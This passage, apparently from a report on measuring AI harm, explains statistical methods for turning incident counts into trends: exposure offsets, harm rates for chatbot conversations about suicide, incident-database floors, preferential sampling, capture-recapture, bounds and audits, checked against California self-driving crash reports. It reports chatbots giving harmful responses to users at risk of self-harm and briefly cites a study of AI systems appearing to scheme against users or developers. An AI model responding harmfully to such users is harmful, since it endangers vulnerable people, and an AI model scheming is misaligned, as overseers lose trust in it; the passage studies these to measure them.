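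Finally, stars are a poor measure of use. A person can star a program and never run it, or make hundreds of deepfakes with a paid app and never visit GitHub. The researchers chose the leading projects as of December 2025, which leaves out tools that were popular earlier and then disappeared. The rescaled index can also grow at most tenfold, even if the number of stars grew a hundredfold.

These flaws matter most for the end of the series. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier segment, yet excess risk was close to average. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to the rapid growth in stars, but leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful for a given level of tool availability or the index had grown faster than the number of incidents. The model's accelerating trend would also have raised the expected count. Choosing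 between these explanations would require a better measure of how many deepfakes people make.

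## Separating harm per use from growth in use

The index of GitHub stars in the deepfake study was meant to measure exposure. Measuring exposure matters because if use quadruples, total harm can double even as harm per use halves. People planning services for victims need to know the total, but judging whether the chatbot's safeguards work requires knowing the harm per use.

### Choosing a denominator

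The denominator of a harm rate should count the occasions on which the harm could have happened, among the same people and over the same period as the numerator. If the numerator covers only US conversations, dividing by worldwide users would make the rate fall whenever the chatbot gained users in India, even if nothing changed for Americans.

Whether harm per use appears to rise or fall can depend on how use is measured. Mengesha and colleagues tried to track wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition errors. They estimated that the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology rose from 25 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, while police searches on one commercial service doubled. If wrongful arrests had risen by half over that period, they would have risen 39 percent per jurisdiction using the technology but fallen 25 percent per search. The best measure of use would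 be the number of arrests that began with a facial recognition lead, but there is no national inventory even of searches by state and local police. Use is easier to measure for self-driving cars, because every mile driven is a chance to crash.

### Exposure as an offset

In a count regression, exposure multiplies the expected count:

μₜ = exposureₜ × e^(a + bt)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

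log μₜ = log(exposureₜ) + a + bt

The first term on the right is the offset. It has no coefficient to estimate because, in this model, doubling use at the same harm rate doubles incidents. Suppose recorded incidents rise from 100 to 150 in a year while use doubles. Without the offset, b is log 1.5 = 0.41, which means recorded incidents grew 50 percent. With the offset, b is 0.41 − 0.69 = −0.29 after rounding, which means recorded incidents per use fell 25 percent.

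An analyst who doubts that incidents rise in proportion to use can estimate a coefficient for log exposure. A coefficient of 0.6 would mean that doubling use raises incidents by only 52 percent. But AI use has risen nearly every year, so in a short series the effect of use is hard to separate from the effect of time.

The regression treats exposure as known exactly, so any error in the estimated growth of exposure becomes an error in the estimated harm rate. If use and incidents both doubled but the analyst believes use tripled, the harm rate will seem to have fallen by a third. The slope also includes any change in capture probability, so it measures the trend in *recorded* incidents per use.

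### The monitoring-question framework

Mengesha and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by estimating total harm from other sources where they can, and using incident databases only to estimate the minimum. Their method compares two periods and starts with a *monitoring question* that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and the timeframe. If a search finds few incidents that fit the whole question but many that fit only part of it, the question may be too narrow.

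The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each period, using the best evidence available.

| Tier | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement, such as official crash filings |
| 2 | A combination of partial or indirect sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | No estimate |

Tier 4 applies when the experts cannot agree or their estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. The whole result has the same confidence level as its weakest estimate.

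Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate, and the two trends together determine the classification.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

These labels describe directions, not amounts. A "mitigating" harm can be large and growing, if use grows faster than the rate falls.

Because the estimates are rough, the analyst gives each of the four numbers an *uncertainty factor*. A factor of 2 means a 95 percent interval from half to twice the estimate. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and classifies each draw. It excludes any value for harm below the number of matching events already in a database. A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5 percent of flat.

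### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example produced the earlier figure of about 4 million harmful US conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025. The exposure is all conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot on these subjects. No complete source exists, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate for 2024 and 2025.

They started from ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and counted 18 percent of the total as American. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They took the share having relevant conversations from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They derived the share of bad responses from the same document.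 It was about 60 percent until July 2025, then fell to 20 percent in August and September, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and to 8 percent after an update in October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the classification is "mitigating." With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the published probabilities are 58.6 percent mitigating, 31.6 percent unclassifiable and 9.8 percent escalating.

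These figures are shares of the random draws, adjusted by a penalty for disagreement about direction. Before the penalty, under the stated assumptions, about 82 percent of draws are mitigating, 14 percent escalating and 4 percent too close to flat to classify. To apply the penalty, the method subtracts the share of draws in which the harm rate rises from the share in which it falls, does the same for exposure, and multiplies the two results. Here that gives about 0.69, which becomes the total for all four trajectories, and the rest goes to "unclassifiable." The penalty is a cautious convention, so 58.6 percent understates the chance, given the inputs, that the harm rate fell.

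Annual totals also hide a reversal. By the framework's inputs, about 31,000 US users a week received harmful responses in January 2024 (0.15 percent of 34 million, times 60 percent). That figure rose to roughly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to 29,000 by December. Total harm was therefore higher in 2025 than in 2024, even though the weekly figure ended 2025 slightly below its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

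### What the fall in the harm rate rests on

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of harmful responses, so exposure cancels out when harm is divided by exposure. If the estimate of US users in 2025 is 20 percent too high, so is the estimate of harmful responses, and the rate stays at 33 percent. But the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, which adds spurious uncertainty to the rate.

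The assumption of constant prevalence mostly cancels too. OpenAI published the 0.15 percent figure in October 2025, and the calculation applies it to every month back to January 2024. A different figure for 2024 would leave that year's harm rate at 60 percent but change both totals. If 0.25 percent of users had such conversations in 2024, harmful responses did not increase. If 0.45 percent did, exposure did not increase either, and the "mitigating" label would no longer apply. However, the 2024 figure was more likely below 0.15 percent than above it. In a survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32 percent of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024, which suggests that sensitive conversations were becoming more common.

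The results therefore depend almost entirely on the shares of bad responses, which are the weakest inputs. These shares come from tests on conversations that OpenAI selected as likely to produce bad responses, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The downward trend would remain if failures in ordinary conversations fell in the same proportion as in the tests.

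There is some evidence that they did for the October update. OpenAI estimates that the update cut bad responses about self-harm by 65 percent in real traffic, close to the 60 percent cut in the calculation (from 20 to 8 percent). The larger drop, from 60 to 20 percent when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, is much less well supported. Clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October model on difficult conversations found 52 percent fewer bad answers from the October model, but a drop from 60 to 8 percent would be a cut of 87 percent.

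An outside test suggests that the first version of GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reports that campaigners, identified by Futurism as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, gave both models the same 120 prompts. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it closely matches the clinicians' result. If the October model was 52 percent better than GPT-4o and 60 percent better than the August model, the August model was about 20 percent worse than GPT-4o.

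The calculation also applies ChatGPT's improvement to every other chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of use was falling from around 80 to around 60 percent. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, designs its chatbots to be engaging and agreeable, so they may fail in quite different ways.

The table applies the framework's method to other assumptions, with monthly use reconstructed from the published figures. The fourth row assumes that other companies had 40 percent of use in 2025 and kept a 60 percent failure rate. The last row uses the clinicians' comparison.

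| Assumption | Change in harm rate | Mitigating | Escalating | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −44% | 59% | 10% | 32% |
| Uncertainty factor for harm of 1.5 | −44% | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| Uncertainty factor for harm of 3 | −44% | 39% | 12% | 49% |
| Other companies did not improve | −27% | 29% | 12% | 59% |
| October model 52% better than GPT-4o | −15% | 13% | 8% | 78% |

The uncertainty factors are the analysts' rough judgments, and the framework has no formula for setting them. Raising the factor for harm from 1.5 to 3 turns a fairly confident result into a doubtful one. The last two rows matter more, because they replace an assumption with a reasonable alternative. The harm rate still falls in both, but by so little that the method would mostly abstain. There is good evidence of a decline for ChatGPT in late 2025, but not of a decline of nearly half across all chatbots.

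### How the database minimum reached 10,014

Incident databases should supply a lower bound for the harm estimate. Here, a language model estimated a range for each matching AIID entry, and the lower bound is the sum of the low ends of those ranges. Composite stories raised that sum from 2 in 2024 to 10,014 in 2025.

The 2024 total consisted of two suicides. Of the 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories. One composite is almost certainly the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, titled "At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots." Its only attached news report, CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), describes chatbots that encourage self-harm, but the report's figure of 10,000 refers to chatbots advertised as sexualized personas of minors. The floor therefore consists almost entirely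 of products built for a different harm, rather than conversations. Without that entry, the floor would be about 14.

The upper end of the 2025 range, 110,025, probably comes mostly from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*, which records OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of a mental health crisis. That estimate covers users at risk, regardless of what the chatbot told them. Counting them as harmful responses adds exposure to the numerator when it belongs in the denominator.

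An entry about a single case can also contain a composite story. One AIM record, OECD's *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (2025), combines a Texas mother's lawsuit over her son's chatbot conversations with a report on harmful chatbots in general.

None of this affected the classification, because a floor of 10,014 hardly constrains an estimate of 4 million. It would matter for a rarer harm, where one such entry could raise the estimate several hundredfold. The paper also describes the floor's rise as consistent with its other estimates, but its own procedure rules out estimating a trend from the database when either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two.

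### An index for generative AI as a whole

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts a broader measure, a counterpart to road deaths per mile for all of frontier AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combined four measures of things going wrong: generative AI incidents in the AIID, lawsuits, moderation figures from OpenAI, and account bans and child-safety reports from Anthropic. It combined five measures of use: ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text models process, and business spending on access to models, which counted double. The company set each series to 1 in 2023, where it had data, and averaged them.

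By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to 19.6 percent of the 2023 level, a drop of about 56 percent a year.

To test the result, the company recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. With any one series removed, the 2025 ratio was between 11 and 31 percent of its starting level. The ratio did not fall when the company dropped both the AIID and the lawsuits, which left only company disclosures with little 2023 data and raised the incident index to 145.8.

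Missing data may also affect the main result. Removing ChatGPT's weekly users from the usage index raises it from 19.26 to 33.58. If the index were a simple average of six equally weighted series, removing one could raise it to 23.1 at most. Gaps in the 2023 data are the most likely reason for the larger increase, so the size of the decline depends partly on how the company filled them.

Leaving out a series also cannot reveal a bias that several series share. Lawsuits and news stories tend to follow the harm, sometimes by years, so reported incidents will lag behind use when use is growing fast. Fading press coverage of routine failures would also lower the ratio of incidents to use, even if AI were no safer. Other biases raise the ratio, because OpenAI and Anthropic report more violations when they invest in finding them and include harm they prevented in their figures.

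The incidents in the numerator are also poorly matched to the use measured in the denominator. The lawsuits include copyright cases over training data, which depend on how a company built its model, not on how often people use it. Business spending grew 25-fold, while most of the recorded incidents involve consumers. Reasoning models process far more text per answer than older ones, which inflates measured use without adding occasions for harm.

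The best-matched comparison in the appendix uses only OpenAI data. The company's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by only about 12 percent. Better detection may be hiding a larger improvement. Still, the gap between this decline and the index's 56 percent a year is a reason to trust the direction of the index more than its size.

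Losses can rise even when the rate of incidents falls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the worst cases have become more serious, from a chatbot inventing an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. If incidents per use halve while the average loss triples, the loss per use rises by 50 percent.

### Why attacks and fraud often lack a denominator

To measure harm per use for attacks that use AI, the right denominator is the number of attempts, including failures, but often nobody can observe it. A chatbot company can count conversations because they pass through its own systems, but a criminal who uses AI to attack a bank has no reason to report the attempt, and a bank that stops the attack seldom publicizes it.

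Mengesha and colleagues met this problem when they examined AI-enabled attacks on financial companies with at least 1,000 employees. Verizon, which collects reports of security incidents, recorded 117 data breaches at such companies in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. Breaches made up about 87 percent of all recorded incidents at these companies in the first year and 96 percent in the second. Attackers do not succeed that often, so large companies probably handle failed attacks internally, which leaves an incident count, the intended denominator, made up mostly of successes. The breach count, the numerator, is also unreliable, because breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 and most of the records did not give the company's size. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that did not, and the researchers declined to classify the trend.

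The number of potential victims is easier to find than the number of scam attempts, but complaints per potential victim measure the risk to the public, not how well each attempt works. FBI figures in the same paper show that complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of American adults online was stable at about 249 million, so complaints per internet user rose by about half. If the number of scam attempts tripled over the same period, complaints per attempt fell by about half, but that rate can't be calculated without a count of attempts.

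Even the first figure covers all investment fraud, whether or not it involved AI. The FBI began reporting AI's role separately only in 2025, when about 4,400 of the complaints mentioned it, so there was no earlier figure for comparison. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that deepfake scam attempts were growing faster than the number of victims, which would make the trend "mitigating." They still called the trend unclassifiable because they could not quantify the attempts.

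## Estimating or bounding what was never reported

Corrections for delay, attention and use apply only to events that eventually reach a database. They don't account for a scam that the victim never recognizes or an attack that a bank stops and doesn't disclose. Researchers who study pollution, war and disease have methods for estimating what their records leave out. Each method replaces the missing data with an assumption, so the accuracy of the result depends on how accurate that assumption is.

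### What the gaps depend on

Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the events. For example, if a server fault deletes one submission in ten regardless of subject, the count is 10 percent too low, but the mix of harms and their average severity remain accurate, apart from random variation.

Data are *missing at random* if recorded variables explain which data are missing. Suppose editors find 20 percent of the incidents covered in English and 5 percent of those covered in Spanish, and incidents within each language are equally likely to be found. The database then overstates the English share, but an analyst who knows each entry's language and the two percentages can correct for that.

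Data are *missing not at random* if whether a value is missing still depends on the value itself after the analyst has accounted for everything on record. If journalists cover a scam because the loss was large, the unrecorded scams were smaller, but the analyst cannot tell from the recorded ones how much smaller. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) describes such a gap in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a widely used record of organized violence. Using experts' judgments, the paper estimates that the undercount falls from around 100 percent for events with one death to around 30 percent for events with 100. If those percentages are relative to the recorded figure, the smallest events have about one missing death for each recorded one.

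### Preferential sampling

Suppose ten regions have harm rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and a database covers only the five with the highest rates. The observed average is 8, but the true average is 5.5. More precise measurements of the same five regions would not close the gap, and the usual Gaussian process variance would not reveal it. If the database expands to all ten regions the next year and nothing else changes, the observed average drops to 5.5, and AI appears to have become 31 percent safer.

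*Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling* (Diggle, Menezes and Su, 2009) defines sampling as preferential when the choice of locations and the quantity of interest are statistically dependent, as when prospectors drill where they expect rich ore. The definition excludes dependence that comes entirely from known variables. For example, if larger cities have both more AI harm and more reporters, an analyst who adjusts for city size may be able to ignore the remaining gaps in reporting.

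A simulation in the same paper separates this problem from uneven coverage. It generated surfaces with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, then used 100 sample points to predict the value at one spot near the middle. When the points were placed randomly, the average error was close to zero. When they were concentrated where the surface was high, predictions were too high by about 1.05 on average. When they were just as clustered but in places unrelated to the surface's height, the average error was again near zero, although the typical error was about twice as large as with random points.

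To correct the bias, Diggle and colleagues model the values and the sampling together:

measured value at x = μ + S(x) + noise

log(density of sample points at x) = α + βS(x)

Here S(x) is a Gaussian process that describes how far the true surface lies above or below its mean μ, and α sets the overall number of points. The *preference parameter* β is zero if sampling ignores the surface. If β is 2, a place where the surface is one unit higher gets about 7.4 times as many points. When β is positive, empty areas are evidence of low values. The model assumes that preference follows this exact formula, with the same β everywhere, and that no other influence on the sampling pattern needs modeling.

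In Diggle and colleagues' real example, the estimated direction of the sampling bias depends on whether the true average is assumed to have stayed the same. Lead in moss was measured at 63 places in Galicia, Spain, in 1997 and at 132 places on a near-regular grid in 2000. The average fell from 4.72 to 2.15 micrograms per gram. Either pollution fell, or the 1997 survey had favored polluted places. Diggle and colleagues allowed the true average to differ between the years and estimated β at −2.2, meaning that the 1997 survey had favored cleaner places. They found this counterintuitive because the heavily sampled north is more industrial, but the 1997 readings support it, since lead levels were lower in the north than in the south. If they had assumed an unchanged average, they would have had to conclude that the survey had favored polluted places.

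Even this estimate needed the 2000 grid, because the researchers could not determine β when they fitted the model to the 1997 survey alone. They suggest that analysts in this position try a range of values for β and see how much the conclusions change. Anyone modeling AI incidents is in this position, because there is no equivalent of that grid for AI harm to compare with news reports.

A steady preference biases trends less than levels. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics*, proved that under a general version of this model, ordinary regression gets every slope right in large samples and only the intercept wrong. In the formula above, the intercept is too high by β times the variance of S. For example, if the measured values are logarithms of harm rates with a variance of 1.5, and β is 0.2 every year, the estimated log rate is always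 0.3 too high and the estimated growth rate is correct. If β rises to 0.4 in the second year, the error rises to 0.6, and the analyst sees 35 percent growth that didn't happen.

### Weighting the recorded events

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each recorded event as 1/p events, where p is the event's chance of being recorded, so an event with a 25 percent chance counts as four. The method doesn't require a model of the harm itself.

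The method can correct the reporting bias in an earlier invented example, in which a database captures 40 percent of dramatic harms and 1 percent of slow ones. The total number of harmful events stays at 1,000 a year, but the share of dramatic ones doubles.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic harms recorded | 40 | 80 |
| Slow harms recorded | 9 | 8 |
| Unweighted total | 49 | 88 |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
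| Weighted total if slow harms are never recorded | 100 | 200 |

The weights correct a false 80 percent rise to the true flat trend. They also make the result sensitive to errors in the assumed capture probabilities, because each recorded slow harm counts as 100 events. If the analyst assumed a capture probability of 2 percent for slow harms when the true value was 1 percent, the estimate of slow harms would be half the true number.

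In the last row, slow harms have no chance of being recorded. There are no records of them to multiply, so the weighted total covers only dramatic harms and doubles while the true total stays the same. *Unbiasing estimates from preferentially sampled spatial data* (Shaddick and Zidek, 2012) therefore lists a probability above zero as a condition of the method.

Shaddick and Zidek used weighting to study British monitors of black smoke, a measure of soot. Only 193 of the 624 sites operating in 1970 were left by 1996, and from 1982 the cleaner sites were more likely to close. The researchers estimated each site's chance of staying open from its past readings and gave more weight to surviving sites that had been more likely to close. This lowered the estimated number of sites above a European guide value from 15 to 7 for 1987 and from 12 to 3 for 1988. The unadjusted figures were presumably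 already scaled up to all 624 sites, since weights of at least 1 can't lower a raw count.

This worked because the researchers had a list of the closed sites and their earlier readings. An incident database has no list of the events it missed, and the probabilities cannot be estimated from its counts alone. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that counts alone are insufficient even in the simple case where events occur and people report them at steady rates.

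Weighting also couldn't correct for the places the 1970 network had left out. According to *A general theory for preferential sampling in environmental networks*, the British monitors were unrepresentative of much of the country throughout the network's life, which may have led to severe over-reporting of pollution. AI harms that never make the news are like the places that never had a monitor.

### Capture–recapture with two databases

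*Capture–recapture* estimates the number of missing events from the overlap between two lists. Biologists developed it to count animals, and researchers now also use it to count hidden human populations. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) cites studies of opiate users in Barcelona and Dublin and of unreported road deaths in developing countries.

Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 300, and 60 appear in both. The first database therefore contains 60/300, or 20 percent, of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 20 percent of all incidents, the total is 200/0.20 = 1,000. In general,

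estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) / number shared

The calculation assumes that an incident's presence in one list does not affect its chance of being in the other. Databases compiled from the same newspapers violate this assumption. If common sources raise the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate falls by half.

| Shared incidents | Estimated total | 95% interval | Estimated number in neither list |
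|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 820 to 1,180 | 560 |
| 120 | 500 | 460 to 540 | 120 |

If the true total is 1,000, the second interval excludes it and is much narrower than the first. The extra matches look like extra information, so the bias makes the estimate seem more precise.

Lists can be dependent even if their editors never read the same article, because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. Suppose 200 prominent incidents each have an 80 percent chance of appearing on each list, and 800 obscure incidents each have a 5 percent chance. Each list would have 200 incidents, and the two would share 130, so the estimated total would be 308 instead of 1,000. Separate calculations for prominent and obscure incidents would give the right answer, 200 plus 800. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) likewise estimates each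 group of incidents separately. But in this example, the estimate of 800 obscure incidents depends on just two that appear on both lists. If only one did, the estimate would be 1,600, and if none did, there would be no estimate.

Other errors push the estimate up. If the analyst fails to recognize half of the 60 matches, the estimate doubles to 2,000. This is a danger with AI incidents because the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC use different data fields, as Agarwal and Nene found. The estimate also rises when the lists cover different things, because they then share fewer entries. *The Course of News Events* (2026) compared disaster stories in German media with EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and found that fewer than 17 percent of the news events coincided in time with an EM-DAT entry. Many unrecorded disasters could explain the low overlap, but so could differences in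 dating or in what counts as an event.

A third list lets the analyst relax the assumption that the lists are independent. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) describes one such method, which allows for both dependent lists and unequal chances of capture. It performs satisfactorily only when the lists cover more than about 55 percent of the population, a figure that gives more weight to easily captured members. AI has three large incident databases, but they probably approach that coverage only for conspicuous harms such as fatal robotaxi crashes.

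A search found no published capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on the method but do not apply it. They think the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, draw on substantially overlapping sources. Someone could attempt an estimate now, since Allmendinger and colleagues have done much of the matching of records across all three databases.

The chatbot cases from Mengesha and colleagues suggest what such an estimate would miss. For 2025, they found six individual cases of suicide or self-harm in the AIID and three in AIM. The formula gives a total of 6 if all three AIM cases are also in the AIID, 9 if two are, and 18 if only one is. They separately estimated that there were 4 million harmful conversations that year. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the true number would be 4,000, far more than 18. Most of these conversations have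 practically no chance of entering either database, so the overlap between the databases contains no information about them.

### Bounds and the break-even point

An analyst can calculate the range of answers that the missing values allow, instead of estimating those values. In the ten-region example, the five observed rates add up to 40. If no rate can be below 0 or above 10, the other five add between 0 and 50, so the true average is between 4 and 9. If the analyst also knows that no unobserved rate exceeds 6, the lowest observed rate, the range narrows to 4 to 7. Economists call this *partial identification*. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes such bounds for AI incident data but leaves the calculation to future work.

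Very weak assumptions give bounds on incident trends that are too wide to be useful. If we know only that the AIID captured between 1 and 100 percent of harmful events each year, the rise from 233 to 362 recorded incidents is compatible with anything from a 98 percent fall in harmful events to a 155-fold increase.

A limit on how much capture *changed* is more helpful, because the true growth ratio is the recorded ratio divided by the change in capture. If capture rose or fell by at most a factor of 1.5, true growth was between 1.55/1.5 and 1.55 × 1.5, or 1.04 and 2.33 using the unrounded recorded ratio. The last column of the table also allows for random error, using the Poisson approximation.

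| Largest change in capture, either way | Range of true growth | Range with random error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.32 to 1.83 |
| Factor of 1.25 | 1.24 to 1.94 | 1.05 to 2.29 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 1.04 to 2.33 | 0.88 to 2.75 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.78 to 3.11 | 0.66 to 3.66 |

Every value in the middle column fits the recorded counts equally well, so these ranges are not confidence intervals around a best guess of 1.55. More incidents would narrow only the last column.

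The *break-even point* is the change in capture that would account for the whole increase, here a rise of 55 percent. Once random error is included, a rise of 32 percent is enough to make zero growth plausible. Readers who disagree about how press coverage has changed can use the same result. Someone who agrees with *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that capture has been falling can discard growth ratios below 1.55, while someone who thinks publicity raised capture by up to half would keep only those from 1.04 to 1.55.

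Srivastava and Sah also suggest the *E-value*, a related measure from medical research. For a ratio R, it is

R + √(R(R − 1))

which is 2.48 for the AIID's growth. Suppose a single hidden factor, such as the involvement of a famous company, explains the entire rise. It would have to be at least 2.48 times as common among harmful events in 2025 as in 2024, and make an event at least 2.48 times as likely to be recorded. That sounds more reassuring than a break-even point of 55 percent, but it describes the same overall change in capture. Many small changes could also add up to 55 percent without any one of them being that strong.

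### Narrowing the range with audits and surveys

An audit measures capture directly. The auditor finds harmful events without using the database, for example in a random sample of fraud complaints, and then checks what share of them the database contains. Repeating the audit each year shows how capture changes.

Suppose auditors check 600 events a year and find 20 percent of the first year's events in the database and 24 percent of the second year's. The capture rate rose by a factor of 1.2, so the best estimate of true growth is the reported growth divided by that factor, 1.55/1.2 = 1.29. The 95 percent interval is 0.99 to 1.70, accounting for random error in both the audit and the incident counts. Assuming that capture changed by at most a factor of 1.5 gave a range of 0.88 to 2.75. Doubling the audit to 1,200 events a year would narrow the interval to 1.04 to 1.62, which excludes zero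 growth.

Audits need fewer events when the database already captures a large share of them. To measure the change in the capture rate to within about 25 percent either way, auditors would need some 230 events a year if the rate is around 40 percent, but about 7,600 if it is around 2 percent. The sample also has to represent the harms in the trend, since an audit of fraud complaints doesn't measure how well the database captures wrongful arrests.

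Editors could run a smaller audit themselves by intensively searching randomly chosen countries or weeks. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press was an accidental version of this, but Kosovo wasn't chosen at random, so the result can't be extrapolated to other countries. Such a search would also miss any event that nobody had published.

Measuring private harms requires a source that does not depend on publicity. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems, for private harms and for very common ones, such as sexual deepfakes. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 randomly chosen adults each year whether a voice-cloning scam has cost them money, and the share who say yes rises from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. The estimated growth is 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly zero to 68 percent. But victims who never realized that the voice was fake would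 answer no, and if awareness spreads, more of them will answer yes even if the number of scams is constant.

For some harms, only AI developers have the records needed to estimate the true rate. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected public posts on X about AI systems that appeared to scheme against their users or developers. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but that nobody can tell how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

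## Checking incident trends against mandatory crash reports

Checking what share of harmful events the AIID captures requires a list of those events that doesn't depend on the press. Few kinds of AI harm have such a list. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because state law required companies testing them to report their collisions and mileage. An analyst can therefore compare the AIID's trend with an official one and divide both by the distance driven.

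### What California collected

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* rule required companies to report, within ten days, any collision on a public road that damaged property or injured or killed someone. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lists the reports online and had received 915 by January 9, 2026 (California DMV, 2026). Even a scratched bumper counts as damage, so the record can include collisions that journalists don't cover.

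The rule applied only to cars with a testing permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies running commercial services under a deployment permit did not have to send the DMV crash reports or the annual reports that contained mileage. The rule therefore exempted a lot of driving. Waymo, the main robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles in the state from 2023 through September 2025, while test cars from all companies drove 23.4 million from December 2020 to November 2024.

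The Assembly's paper adds that companies sent in crash data for commercial cars anyway, but the public list looks far from complete. It includes roughly 600 collisions from July 2021 through December 2025. Companies reported 1,352 California crashes to the federal government from 2021 to about June 2026. The extra months and some duplicate reports explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

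### How closely the two series agree

Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's monthly counts of self-driving car incidents with the DMV's collision counts from January 2019 to February 2025, a period they give as 85 months.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AIID incidents per month | 0 to 4 |
| Official collisions per month | 0 to 22 |
| Correlation in the same month | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation, with the AIID two months behind | 0.199 |
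| Months assigned to the same phase | 15.3% (9.7% expected by chance) |
| Cohen's kappa for phases | 0.062 |
| Changepoints | 3 in the AIID, 5 in the official series, 2 shared |

A correlation of 0.123 means one series accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. The researchers shifted the series by up to six months in either direction, in case news stories lagged behind official reports, but no shift produced a statistically significant correlation.

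A scheme modeled on disease surveillance sorts each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated," based on how the count compares with its average and whether it has been rising. The two series were in the same phase in 13 of the 85 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical methods applied to the AIID alone cannot recover the official pattern. That seems right, but part of the failure comes from small numbers and would occur even without selective reporting. The DMV's list averages about nine collisions a month, with a variance of about 23. If the AIID had recorded a random 9 percent of them, or about 0.8 a month, the expected correlation between the two monthly counts would be about 0.45, not 1, because chance causes most of the variation in monthly counts of zero, one or two. The observed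 correlation is 0.123, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.33, so the AIID still does worse than a random sample would, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

The small number of AIID incidents also limits how often the two series can agree on phases. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which the scheme labeled "no evidenced occurrence." No month in the official series received that label, so the two series could agree in at most 39 months, and kappa could not exceed about 0.40. The researchers say the official series had at least one collision every month, but the DMV's list has none for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023.

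The labels are also sensitive to the choice of threshold. In the AIID's full 128-month series, raising one threshold to half a standard deviation above average changes the label for 26 months from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated."

The AIID and the official series agree better on changepoints than on the other measures. The AIID series changes level in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024, and the official series does so in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. Two of the AIID's three dates match official dates to the month, which would happen about 1 percent of the time if the AIID's dates were random. But three of the five official changes do not appear in the AIID. The AIID's November 2024 change may also be partly artificial, because the researchers' correction for late reports raises the counts for the last six months of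 the series.

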